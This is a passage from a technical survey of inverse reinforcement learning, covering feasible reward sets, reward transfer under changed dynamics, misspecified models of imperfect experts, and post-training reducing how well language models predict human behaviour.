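With only one expert, a learner can describe the ambiguity about the reward, instead of trying to remove it, by using the feasible reward set. This set contains every reward under which the observed behaviour would be optimal. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Ng and Russell introduced the idea implicitly in 2000, and researchers first analysed its sample complexity in 2021.

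Finding one feasible reward is easy, but finding all of them requires knowing where the actions the expert rejected would have led. For example, whether the robot's reward for being in the cellar could be 5 depends on whether the right button leads there.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner with a simulator that can be started in any state with any action. They proved that the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set grows at least as fast as

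$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right),$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. Sampling every state and action equally often achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. With 100 states and 95% confidence, doubling the number of states nearly quadruples the bound, and doubling the number of steps multiplies it by eight. The factor $S^2A$ is also roughly the number of transition probabilities. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already given a lower bound of order $n\log n$ for $n$ states, for a learner who has to estimate the dynamics from observed trajectories but needs only one suitable reward.

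Most applications provide recordings but no such simulator. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, gave the first methods that learn from recordings with polynomial sample size and running time. They also proved lower bounds showing that this sample size is nearly optimal. Their methods are pessimistic, meaning they give little credit to actions with few examples.

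Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, argue that the usual definition of the feasible set requires more than recordings can provide, because the expert's policy must be optimal even in states the expert never reaches. Their definition requires only that the expert earn the highest possible total reward from its actual starting states. Inferring the reward then doesn't require knowing what the expert would do elsewhere, but it still requires knowing where rejected actions lead.

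Recordings may not contain this information, so Lazzati and colleagues estimate two sets that bracket the feasible set. The larger contains every reward that fits under at least one version of the dynamics compatible with the data, and the smaller contains only rewards that fit under all such versions. Suppose a recording shows the robot going from the hall to the kitchen and staying there, without ever pressing right. A reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere belongs to the smaller set, because the behaviour is optimal wherever the right button leads. A reward that also assigns 5 to the cellar belongs only to the larger set, because the behaviour is optimal if the right button never leads to the cellar.

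The pessimistic algorithm of Lazzati and colleagues returns two estimates of the feasible set. With high probability, one lies inside the true set and the other contains it, even when data are scarce. A designer could use these estimates to check an existing reward. But Lazzati and colleagues also prove a negative result for recordings that come only from a deterministic expert, who never tries the alternatives.

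Additional experts can narrow the set of feasible rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show exactly when adding another imperfect demonstrator makes the set strictly smaller. But the smaller set can take more data to estimate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) finds that estimation is statistically harder when weaker experts are included than with the optimal expert alone.

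A learner can also choose one reward to represent the set of feasible rewards. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proposes the set's centroid, a kind of average. For a deterministic optimal expert, the learner can compute the centroid once it knows which states the expert visits and what the expert does in them. This takes much less information than recovering the whole set, but the centroid doesn't identify the true reward.

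### What recovery costs compared with matching

Recovering a reward doesn't always take more demonstrations than matching the expert. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) consider a noisy expert whose reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The dynamics are deterministic and known to the learner. With enough demonstrations, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to $d/n$ for $n$ trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no estimator achieves a faster rate.

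The error measure gives more weight to changes in the reward that affect the expert's behaviour more, and no weight to shaping that doesn't affect behaviour in this environment. The result therefore concerns the part of the reward that this environment reveals, and a reward that is accurate by this measure can still fail in other environments.

The table compares this result with other results on matching the expert or finding its reward. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, except the logarithm of the number of candidates or features.

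| Goal | What the learner has | Data needed | Meaning of $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a deterministic expert by cloning (Foster, Block and Misra) | A policy class $\Pi$ containing the expert's policy | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon$ trajectories | Lost reward, as a share of the maximum |
| Match the expert with a known-feature reward (Syed and Schapire) | Known dynamics and $d$ features | $H^2\log d/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories | Lost reward |
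| Estimate the revealed part of a noisy expert's reward (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour) | Known, predictable dynamics and $d$ features | $d/\varepsilon$ trajectories | Squared error in the weights |
| Estimate all feasible rewards (Metelli and colleagues) | A simulator | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ samples | Distance between sets of rewards |

The rows count different things, so the numbers can't be compared directly. On the earlier grid of 10,000 squares with four moves, using one feature per square, $\log d$ is about 9 and $S^2A$ is 400 million. But the learner who matches the expert already knows the dynamics, while the one who estimates the feasible set has to learn them. A learner who already knew the dynamics could find the usual feasible set for a deterministic expert by seeing one action in each square, or 10,000 actions in total. That is still far more data than the three walks that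 suggested where the expert was heading.

Under the same noisy-expert assumptions, cloning also has an error rate of $d/n$ if the policy's log action probabilities depend linearly on $d$ features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore conclude that, computation aside, learning a reward is preferable when a simple reward class contains a reward that explains the expert but the policy is hard to describe directly. Cloning is preferable in the opposite case.

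### When the buttons change

Now suppose an electrician swaps the hall's buttons, so that the right one leads to the kitchen. A robot that plans with the true reward will press right and stay in the kitchen, which is worth 9 points starting from the hall. A robot that plans with the shaped reward from the table will still avoid the right button, because its reward for pressing it is −1.71. It will go back and forth between the cellar and the hall forever and never earn a point.

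Shaping works in the original building because the penalty for the right button depends on where that button leads. After the swap, the penalty no longer matches the destination. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) identified this mismatch as a reason learned rewards can fail under new dynamics.

A reward that also depends on the next room could account for the new destination. But pressing right in the hall never led to the kitchen in the original building, so the recordings don't show what reward that transition should have. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the outcome probabilities for a state and action have changed, then for any average reward we choose, some reward function fits the original data perfectly and gives that state and action the chosen average in the new environment. Without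 further assumptions, even unlimited demonstrations in one environment can't guarantee transfer to another.

Fu and colleagues solved this by making the reward depend only on the current state. In the example with three rooms, this rules out all shaping except adding a constant. The shaped reward must be the same for both buttons in the hall, so the kitchen and the cellar must have the same potential. The same requirement in the kitchen means that the kitchen and the hall must have the same potential. All three potentials are therefore equal, and shaping changes every reward by the same amount.

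Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), applies Finn and colleagues' classifier to single transitions instead of whole trajectories. In place of a trajectory's reward, the classifier contains a function with two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The function $g$ represents the reward, and $h$ accounts for the shaping. After training, the learner keeps $g$ and discards $h$. If the environment is deterministic and suitably connected, and the true reward depends only on the state, then completely successful training makes $g$ equal to the true reward plus a constant. If $f$ were instead an unrestricted function of the state and action, it would become the logarithm of the expert's policy, and planning with it in a new environment could reproduce the expert's behavior from the original one.

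Fu and colleagues found that AIRL recovered the true reward on small problems with 16 states and four actions. When they changed the dynamics of simulated control tasks, AIRL's state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. Without such changes, AIRL did about as well as GAIL. However, GAIL's classifier cannot be reused as a reward, because it gives every transition a probability of one half once the learner behaves exactly like the expert.

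Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated their requirements for the environment precisely enough. They call two states linked if different actions can lead to them from the same state. In a deterministic environment, one noisy expert's behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of such links connects all the states. The three rooms meet this condition, but if the robot couldn't leave the kitchen or the cellar, the hall's reward would remain unknown. If actions have random outcomes, the expert's behaviour still determines the reward up to a constant when each state has enough sufficiently different actions. With only one action, the expert makes no choices, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward.

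The true reward must also depend only on the state. A delivery robot may get a higher reward for a gentle push than for a hard one because it uses less electricity, even if both lead to the same place, and a state-only reward can't represent that difference. Fu and colleagues prove that a learned reward must be state-only to give the right behaviour under *all* dynamics. Rewards that include actions could still transfer to a limited range of environments.

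### When transfer is guaranteed

Demonstrations from several environments can replace the state-only assumption. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if experts in two sufficiently different environments are both nearly optimal under the learned reward, the reward transfers to any dynamics. Demonstrations from a single environment can be enough if the new environment is sufficiently similar to the old one. Zhao and colleagues also prove a transfer guarantee under similarity assumptions.

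Outside knowledge can also help recover the reward. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) fix the average immediate reward that a chosen policy earns in each state, for example by specifying that doing nothing always earns zero. This selects one reward from those that differ only by shaping, but it will transfer the wrong reward if the designer's assumption is false. Their guarantee also requires the data to cover the situations that matter in the new environment. They show that learning the reward and the new policy together makes the result less sensitive to errors in the reward than learning the reward first, and test this in a simulator of sepsis treatment.

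Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch the expert. The learner first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then asks for demonstrations wherever they would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After $N$ trajectories, the lost reward in a new environment is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at most

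$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{N} + g_\perp B^2.$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal, and $d_\star$ adjusts this number for noise. The second term depends on the size of the reward, $B$, and on $g_\perp$, which measures how strongly behaviour in the new environment depends on parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations reduce only the first term. The number of available environments affects how long the initial cycle takes, but not the rate at which the error falls afterwards.

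Villin and colleagues tested this on random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had 100 expert trajectories from either one or several of ten training environments. The table shows the largest loss across 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The active learner in the table skipped the initial cycle and did slightly better than the version that included it.

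| Method | Evenly varied training environments | Unevenly varied training environments |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen actively | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Robust imitation, several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

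With demonstrations from only one environment, reward learning transferred worse than cloning, even though the reward learner could compute a new policy for each new environment. Robust imitation, which learns one policy for many environments, came close to the reward methods when the training environments were evenly varied, so much of the improvement there came from the variety of the demonstrations. When the environments were unevenly varied, robust imitation did worse than cloning, and actively choosing the environments made a larger difference.

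In a separate test with 100 mazes, the active learner needed 20 trajectories to do as well as the rotating learner with 100. It often chose mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert wandered at random there, which showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding. These were small problems where the learner knew the dynamics and the amount of noise in the expert's choices, so the results don't show how well the method would work with neural networks or human experts.

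### Succinct, robust and transferable?

Ng and Russell's description of the reward as succinct, robust and transferable fits the robot's true reward well. "One point per step in the kitchen" is short, and the robot can use it to plan in any building whose layout it knows. But a learner doesn't necessarily recover that reward, because the shaped alternative explains a noisy expert equally well, even though it needs a separate number for each button in each room. Succinctness is therefore partly an assumption the learner makes, for example by considering only rewards that depend on the state alone.

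The claim of robustness is the weakest, since a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can become useless when two buttons are swapped. A reward can transfer when the learner can rule out harmful shaping and find a good policy for the new environment. This agrees with Piot and colleagues' tests with changed dynamics, in which learning a reward helped only for some kinds of reward.

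## What happens when the expert makes mistakes?

Suppose a teacher solves algebra problems correctly except for one habit. When a minus sign comes before a bracket, the teacher forgets to change the sign of the second term, so $5-(x-2)$ becomes $3-x$ instead of $7-x$. A generative model of the teacher will reproduce this error without having to represent it as an error. A learner that infers a reward has to decide whether the teacher wants $3-x$ or wants the correct answer but fails to write it. It needs a model of how the teacher's behaviour departs from their goals to make that decision.

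### Noisy choice

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward expected from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. The expert chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost never makes a mistake when $\beta$ is very large. In one-step tasks, this model is the same as the maximum entropy assumption.

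Suppose a commuter takes the train on 88% of days and the bus on 12%. The logarithm of 88/12 is about 2, so $\beta$ times the difference in reward is about 2. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ infers that the train's reward is higher by 2, and one that assumes $\beta = 0.5$ infers that it is higher by 4. Both estimates favor the train, but they differ on how much extra fare it is worth.

A wrong assumption about a bias can do more harm. Suppose a student with $\beta = 1$ chooses each evening between a film, worth 2 immediately, and revision, worth an unknown $R$ ten days later. The student picks the film 73% of the time, so the film's discounted value is higher by 1:

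$$2 - \gamma^{10}R = 1, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad R = \frac{1}{\gamma^{10}}.$$

If the student's daily discount factor is 0.9, revision is worth about 2.9, more than the film. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.99 estimates the value of revision at 1.1, which wrongly implies that the student cares more about films. Increasing the data from 100 evenings to 10,000 reduces the standard error from about 0.25 to about 0.025 but does not correct the estimate.

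Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar problem. Alice had nine days to finish a tedious task and did it on the last one. A perfectly rational person would have done it on the first day or never, because waiting reduced the reward slightly. After six days, a learner that assumed rational choice with random noise was very confident that Alice didn't care about the task. When she did it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the present, never became confident that Alice didn't care.

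A learner can also be wrong about what the expert knows. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes the person knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk.

Checking predictions doesn't reliably expose such errors. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of the person's plans could predict fewer days correctly.

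### A planner and a reward

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer if it doesn't know how rational the expert is. The paper describes the expert by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the expert's biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R)$ is the observed policy. The paper assumes that the learner already knows the whole policy, so further demonstrations would add no information.

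At least four explanations fit the teacher with the sign error.

| Planner | Reward | Why the teacher writes $3-x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Rational except for sign errors | 1 for correct answers, 0 for others | By mistake |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the teacher writes, 0 for anything else | On purpose |
| Anti-rational, always choosing the worst action | −1 for whatever the teacher writes, 0 for anything else | By failing to write anything better |
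| Indifferent, producing the same behaviour for every reward | 0 for everything | For no reason |

The last three explanations are degenerate because they fit any behaviour. Watching a rational expert in enough environments can distinguish rewards that differ by shaping, but it can't distinguish these explanations, because each one can reproduce the teacher's behaviour in every environment.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity $K$ of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation yields the policy if we apply its planner to its reward, so the policy can't be much more complex than the explanation. In the other direction, a program for the policy needs only a few extra lines to become any of the degenerate pairs. For any pair $(p,R)$ that fits,

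$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(\text{policy}) + c_1 \le K(p,R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small in a reasonable programming language. No explanation is therefore much simpler than the degenerate ones.

We can't even use simplicity to determine whether the teacher likes or dislikes correct answers. From any planner $p$ we can build another, $-p$, that reverses the sign of its reward and then plans as $p$ would. The pair $(-p,-R)$ produces the same behaviour as $(p,R)$, and its description is only a couple of minus signs longer.

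Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it must specify the strength of every bias. Their argument against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on this conjecture, since a tie in complexity is enough to leave the learner with no basis for choosing the sensible explanation.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a learner could still combine them, for example by using the indifferent planner in some situations and the fully rational one in others.

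### Unlimited data

Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In his "easy goal inference problem," the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open except in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right.

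Christiano argues that a more accurate model of the expert is always better when the learner only has to match the expert. To do better than the expert, the learner must also know which parts of the behaviour to discard, and even a perfectly accurate prediction of the behaviour doesn't contain that information. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

He also doubts that a model of human imperfections would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. If he is right, this undermines the argument that a reward needs fewer demonstrations because it is succinct. A learner that doesn't know the planner has to search a class of pairs, whose log-cardinality is

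$$\log|\mathcal{P}| + \log|\mathcal{R}|,$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the class of planners. A short reward saves nothing if the planner needs as many bits as the policy. The saving survives only if the learner already has a small class of planners that contains the right one.

### Assumptions from outside the data

People do judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that nobody could learn from observed behaviour alone. These "normative assumptions" are about what counts as roughly rational and which goals are likely.

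People's choices may reflect their values better when they have had time to think. Steinhardt and Evans discuss this idea, but note that it is still hard to turn into a safe and practical algorithm. They also describe Bob, who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across many imagined situations, yet most people who know about addiction would hesitate to accept it.

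How the expert reaches a decision is also evidence about the reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, a poker player called Alice has a strong hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want Bob to win and be judging his hand from his confidence. These two rewards are exact opposites. If we could see that her decision procedure uses the cards and ignores Bob's confidence, we would conclude that she wants the money. But this works only if we know which parts of the procedure represent the cards, which is much harder to establish for a brain than for a labelled computer program.

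A small reward class is also a normative assumption. If every candidate is a marking scheme that accepts only valid algebra, none of them rewards the teacher's sign error. Joshi and colleagues also bound the teacher's loss, which is an assumption about the planner because it excludes a teacher who is trying to fail. Their guarantee doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it assumes knowledge that Armstrong and Mindermann's learner lacks.

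### Which errors are harmless?

A model of the expert doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in this model a learner can tolerate when it has unlimited data. One of their standards requires the inferred reward to give the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the other requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

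| What the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The expert is optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong noise level |

The Boltzmann model is the least affected by the expert's mistakes. If the teacher drops the sign in 30% of problems with brackets, the correct answer is still the most common, so the learner infers that it is the best. If the teacher drops the sign in 60% of them, the learner infers that the wrong answer is the best. The model can therefore tolerate occasional mistakes, even if they don't follow the Boltzmann formula, but not a mistake that the expert makes more than half the time.

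None of the three models guarantees the right optimal policies if the learner is wrong about the expert's discount factor or the environment's dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far the inferred reward can then be from the true one, using a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount factor, this distance can be about 0.5, which the paper describes as nearly orthogonal.

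The robot with three rooms shows how this can happen. It earns 1 point per step in the kitchen. Suppose its discount factor is 0.901 but the learner assumes 0.9. A potential of −10,000 for the cellar and zero for the other rooms changes nothing at a discount factor of 0.9, so the learner may return the shaped reward. At 0.901 the potentials no longer cancel, and each step that ends in the cellar leaves a remainder of

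$$(0.9 - 0.901)\times(-10{,}000) = 10.$$

A robot that plans with this reward and the correct discount factor goes to the cellar and stays there. From the hall, the expected total reward is about 101 for going to the cellar and about 9 for going to the kitchen.

This failure requires an enormous potential. A learner biased toward small rewards would be unlikely to choose it. A learner limited to state-based rewards couldn't choose it, because in these three rooms such rewards allow no shaping except a constant. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results if the true reward satisfies the restriction.

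They also prove that a tiny error in the observed policy can cause a very large error in the reward. Suppose two options differ in reward by 0.001. With $\beta = 1$, the expert picks the better one 50.025% of the time. If the options swapped rewards, the expert would pick that same option 49.975% of the time, so a very small error in the estimated policy can reverse the inferred preference. The expert barely prefers either option here, but the distance measure ignores the size of a reward, so reversing this faint preference counts as much as reversing a strong one.

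### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the learner's model of the expert can cause a large error in the inferred reward when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any set of demonstrations, they construct an expert whose behaviour is as close as we like to the learner's model, in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

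Hong and colleagues do this by changing the expert's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. This barely affects the expert's overall behaviour but greatly changes the likelihood of the recordings, which is all the learner uses. They point out that a real person is unlikely to have biases at exactly the recorded actions.

Their positive result rules out such cases by assuming that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters $\theta$, with a constant $c$ that measures how sharply it curves. Then

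$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\right],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's actual policy, $\tilde\pi$ is the learner's model of it, and the average on the right is over states the expert visits. Halving the divergence between model and expert halves the bound on the squared error.

For a wrong discount factor, the bound on the divergence is a multiple of the difference between the two factors, but the multiple can be very large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 400. The divergence between an expert who always picks the same action and a model that picks all four equally often is about 1.4, so the bound is uninformative here.

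The experiments were more encouraging. In grid worlds, simulated experts underestimated how often they would slip in a random direction or cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, some experts misjudged the effect of the engines and others hadn't finished learning. In each case, small errors in the model of the expert led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. Many crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved the learner's model from near-optimal play towards a policy cloned from these recordings.

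These tests had only one unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad. With so few candidate rewards, the learner cannot introduce the hidden potentials used in Skalse and Abate's proof. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists in practice. They add that a small difference in parameters can still reverse the ranking of policies. The two sets of results are compatible. Errors in the human model seem manageable when outside knowledge has already narrowed the reward to a few parameters, but we have no such assurance for a large, flexible reward model.

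### Learning from several imperfect experts

A learner could try to infer the expert's biases along with the reward. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and others tried this in 2019 with demonstrations from many similar tasks, and concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. Hong and colleagues also cite *Human irrationality* (2021), which found that an irrational expert can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one if the learner knows the type of irrationality.

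Some researchers build a specific kind of error into the planner. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models people who plan a little, act and then plan again, so the learner can infer a goal even from a failed attempt. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers the reward of an expert who is still learning. Earlier work modelled a person who learns while a robot helps, but it made stronger assumptions about how the person learns and aimed only to help the person, not infer the reward.

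Kim and colleagues assume a known upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with an optimal policy, rather than modeling the errors in detail. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within its limit. The researchers prove that this can recover the rewards consistent with an optimal expert if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal, or if the demonstrators are all poor but their skills differ enough that together they rule out the wrong rewards.

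They tested the second situation on a 400-square grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The table shows how much an optimal policy appears to lose under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps (zero is best).

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on each demonstrator's loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy on the pooled data | 0.564 | 0.550 |

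Maximum entropy tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, and with 20 demonstrators, 19 ignore any given portal. The other method can learn from the one demonstrator who uses it, because a reward that strongly favoured the long way round would push that demonstrator over its limit.

A test with a language model of 1.5 billion parameters gave a similar result. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one arithmetic tool and made errors with the other four. With data from all five, the learned model ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, compared with 64% with data from one demonstrator. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

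The method still needs assumptions from outside the data. If a limit is too strict, it can exclude the true reward, and more demonstrations won't correct this. Kim and colleagues suggest adjusting the limits by trial and error when they are unknown. A constant reward also satisfies every limit, because all policies perform equally well under it. The learner therefore picks the reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy assumed to be bad.

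An apparent mistake may also mean that the reward class is too small. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a reward's features inevitably miss some of what the expert cared about. For example, a driver may take a longer road for the view, but a learner whose features include only time and fuel will treat that choice as an error.

### Is the saving worth the risk?

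A learner that only has to match the expert can mostly do without a model of the expert's errors. Reward hedging compares the learner's score with the expert's, so it never has to separate the expert's mistakes from the expert's goals. It does need a reward class that contains the true reward, and many more demonstrations if the expert is often wrong.

A learner that relies on a wrong model of the expert has an error that doesn't shrink with more data. Suppose, for illustration, that a cloned policy's loss relative to the expert is $1000/m$ after $m$ demonstrations, while a reward learner's is $100/m + 0.05$. To reduce the loss to 0.1, the reward learner needs 2,000 demonstrations and cloning needs 10,000. Cloning can reduce it to 0.02 with 50,000 demonstrations, but the reward learner's loss always stays above 0.05. The reward learner has the lower loss only with fewer than 18,000 demonstrations.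 Reward learning is therefore useful when demonstrations are scarce and the permanent error is smaller than the acceptable error.

If the aim is to do better than the expert, cloning won't work, because a perfect copy keeps every mistake. It may then be worth risking a wrong model of the expert's errors, but only if someone can check the result. Marking the learner's own answers is a better check than predicting held-out demonstrations, which is weak, as the example of 99 days of boring work shows. With 400 marked answers and an accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about one percentage point, small enough to detect a permanent loss of five points. But marking requires judgements about what is correct, which the demonstrations alone don't provide.

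## When is a reward the right thing to learn?

Whether to learn a reward or a generative model depends on what the program is for. Suppose a school has recordings of students solving algebra problems and wants two programs. One should produce an answer key without the students' errors. The other should simulate a student so that trainee teachers can practise finding mistakes, which means it has to make errors about as often as real students do.

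| Purpose | What a reward adds | What a generative model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Do as well as the expert in the same setting | Freedom to ignore the expert's style | Good behaviour that nobody has to explain |
| Do better than the expert | A standard for judging new behaviour | The expert's mistakes, but also a supply of sensible attempts |
| Act in a changed setting | A goal to plan for | Routines, which may no longer work |
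| Predict or simulate the expert | A reason for choices in unfamiliar situations | How often the expert does each thing, errors included |
| Find out what people want | A guess at their goals | The behaviour that any such guess has to explain |

A generative model can sometimes outperform the expert it learned from without a reward. A program that always gives the model's most probable final answer avoids the expert's occasional mistakes, but not mistakes the expert usually makes. To go beyond anything the expert would write, the program needs a way to score new answers.

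Rewards can also help predict behaviour in a new situation where past behaviour is a poor guide, as in Lucas's argument. If the train fare doubles, a reward that includes the fare, combined with a model of how commuters choose, can predict their response as long as the same reward function still applies at the new fare.

### What disappears when only reward counts

Suppose 60% of people answer A to a survey question and 40% answer B. A program that earns a point for guessing a random person's answer should always guess A, which is right 60% of the time. A program that guesses A and B in the same proportions as people do is right only 52% of the time. But a survey simulated with the first program would show everybody answering A.

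A reward can train a program to give the right proportions if the program outputs probabilities instead of a single answer. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability the program gave to each person's actual answer, the average reward is highest when the program outputs 60% and 40%. This reward is the log-loss of behavioural cloning with the sign reversed, so maximising it is the same as fitting a generative model.

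Developers who train language models on a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from a starting policy $\pi_0$. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Two answers with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities, so some variety survives. But with $\beta = 0.01$, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the probability of the higher-reward answer relative to the other by about 22,000.

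Language models get worse at predicting people after the training that turns them into assistants. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave the participants' responses higher probability than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. In one model family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The post-trained models were also worse at picking the most common response, so less random output can't be the only cause of the gap.

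The loss depends on the kind of behaviour. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted people's decisions in bargaining and other multi-round games. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In one-round games, the post-trained model predicted better about four times as often as the base model, and post-trained models also did better on choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training favours behaviour people approve of, which is a fair guide to a first move but a poor one once players start to retaliate or build trust.

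Neither study isolates the effect of a reward, since post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which can reduce variety by itself. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute this to fine-tuning data that are much less varied than pretraining text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 models and finds that the same training method can preserve or reduce variety, depending on the data the model was trained on beforehand. A generative model keeps the variety of its demonstrations, which may be less than its users want.

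Further training can also improve prediction when that is its aim. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments. Centaur predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

### Can matching a distribution make answers worse?

Joshi and colleagues aim for one good answer to each question, and they quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice not to "solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Where people disagree, they would have the model give a fuller answer that reflects the uncertainty.

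A stronger argument is that fitting a distribution can itself cause false answers, even when the training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this by turning a language model into a judge of which statements are valid. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of plausible valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. If the judge is wrong on a share $e$ of them, then the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

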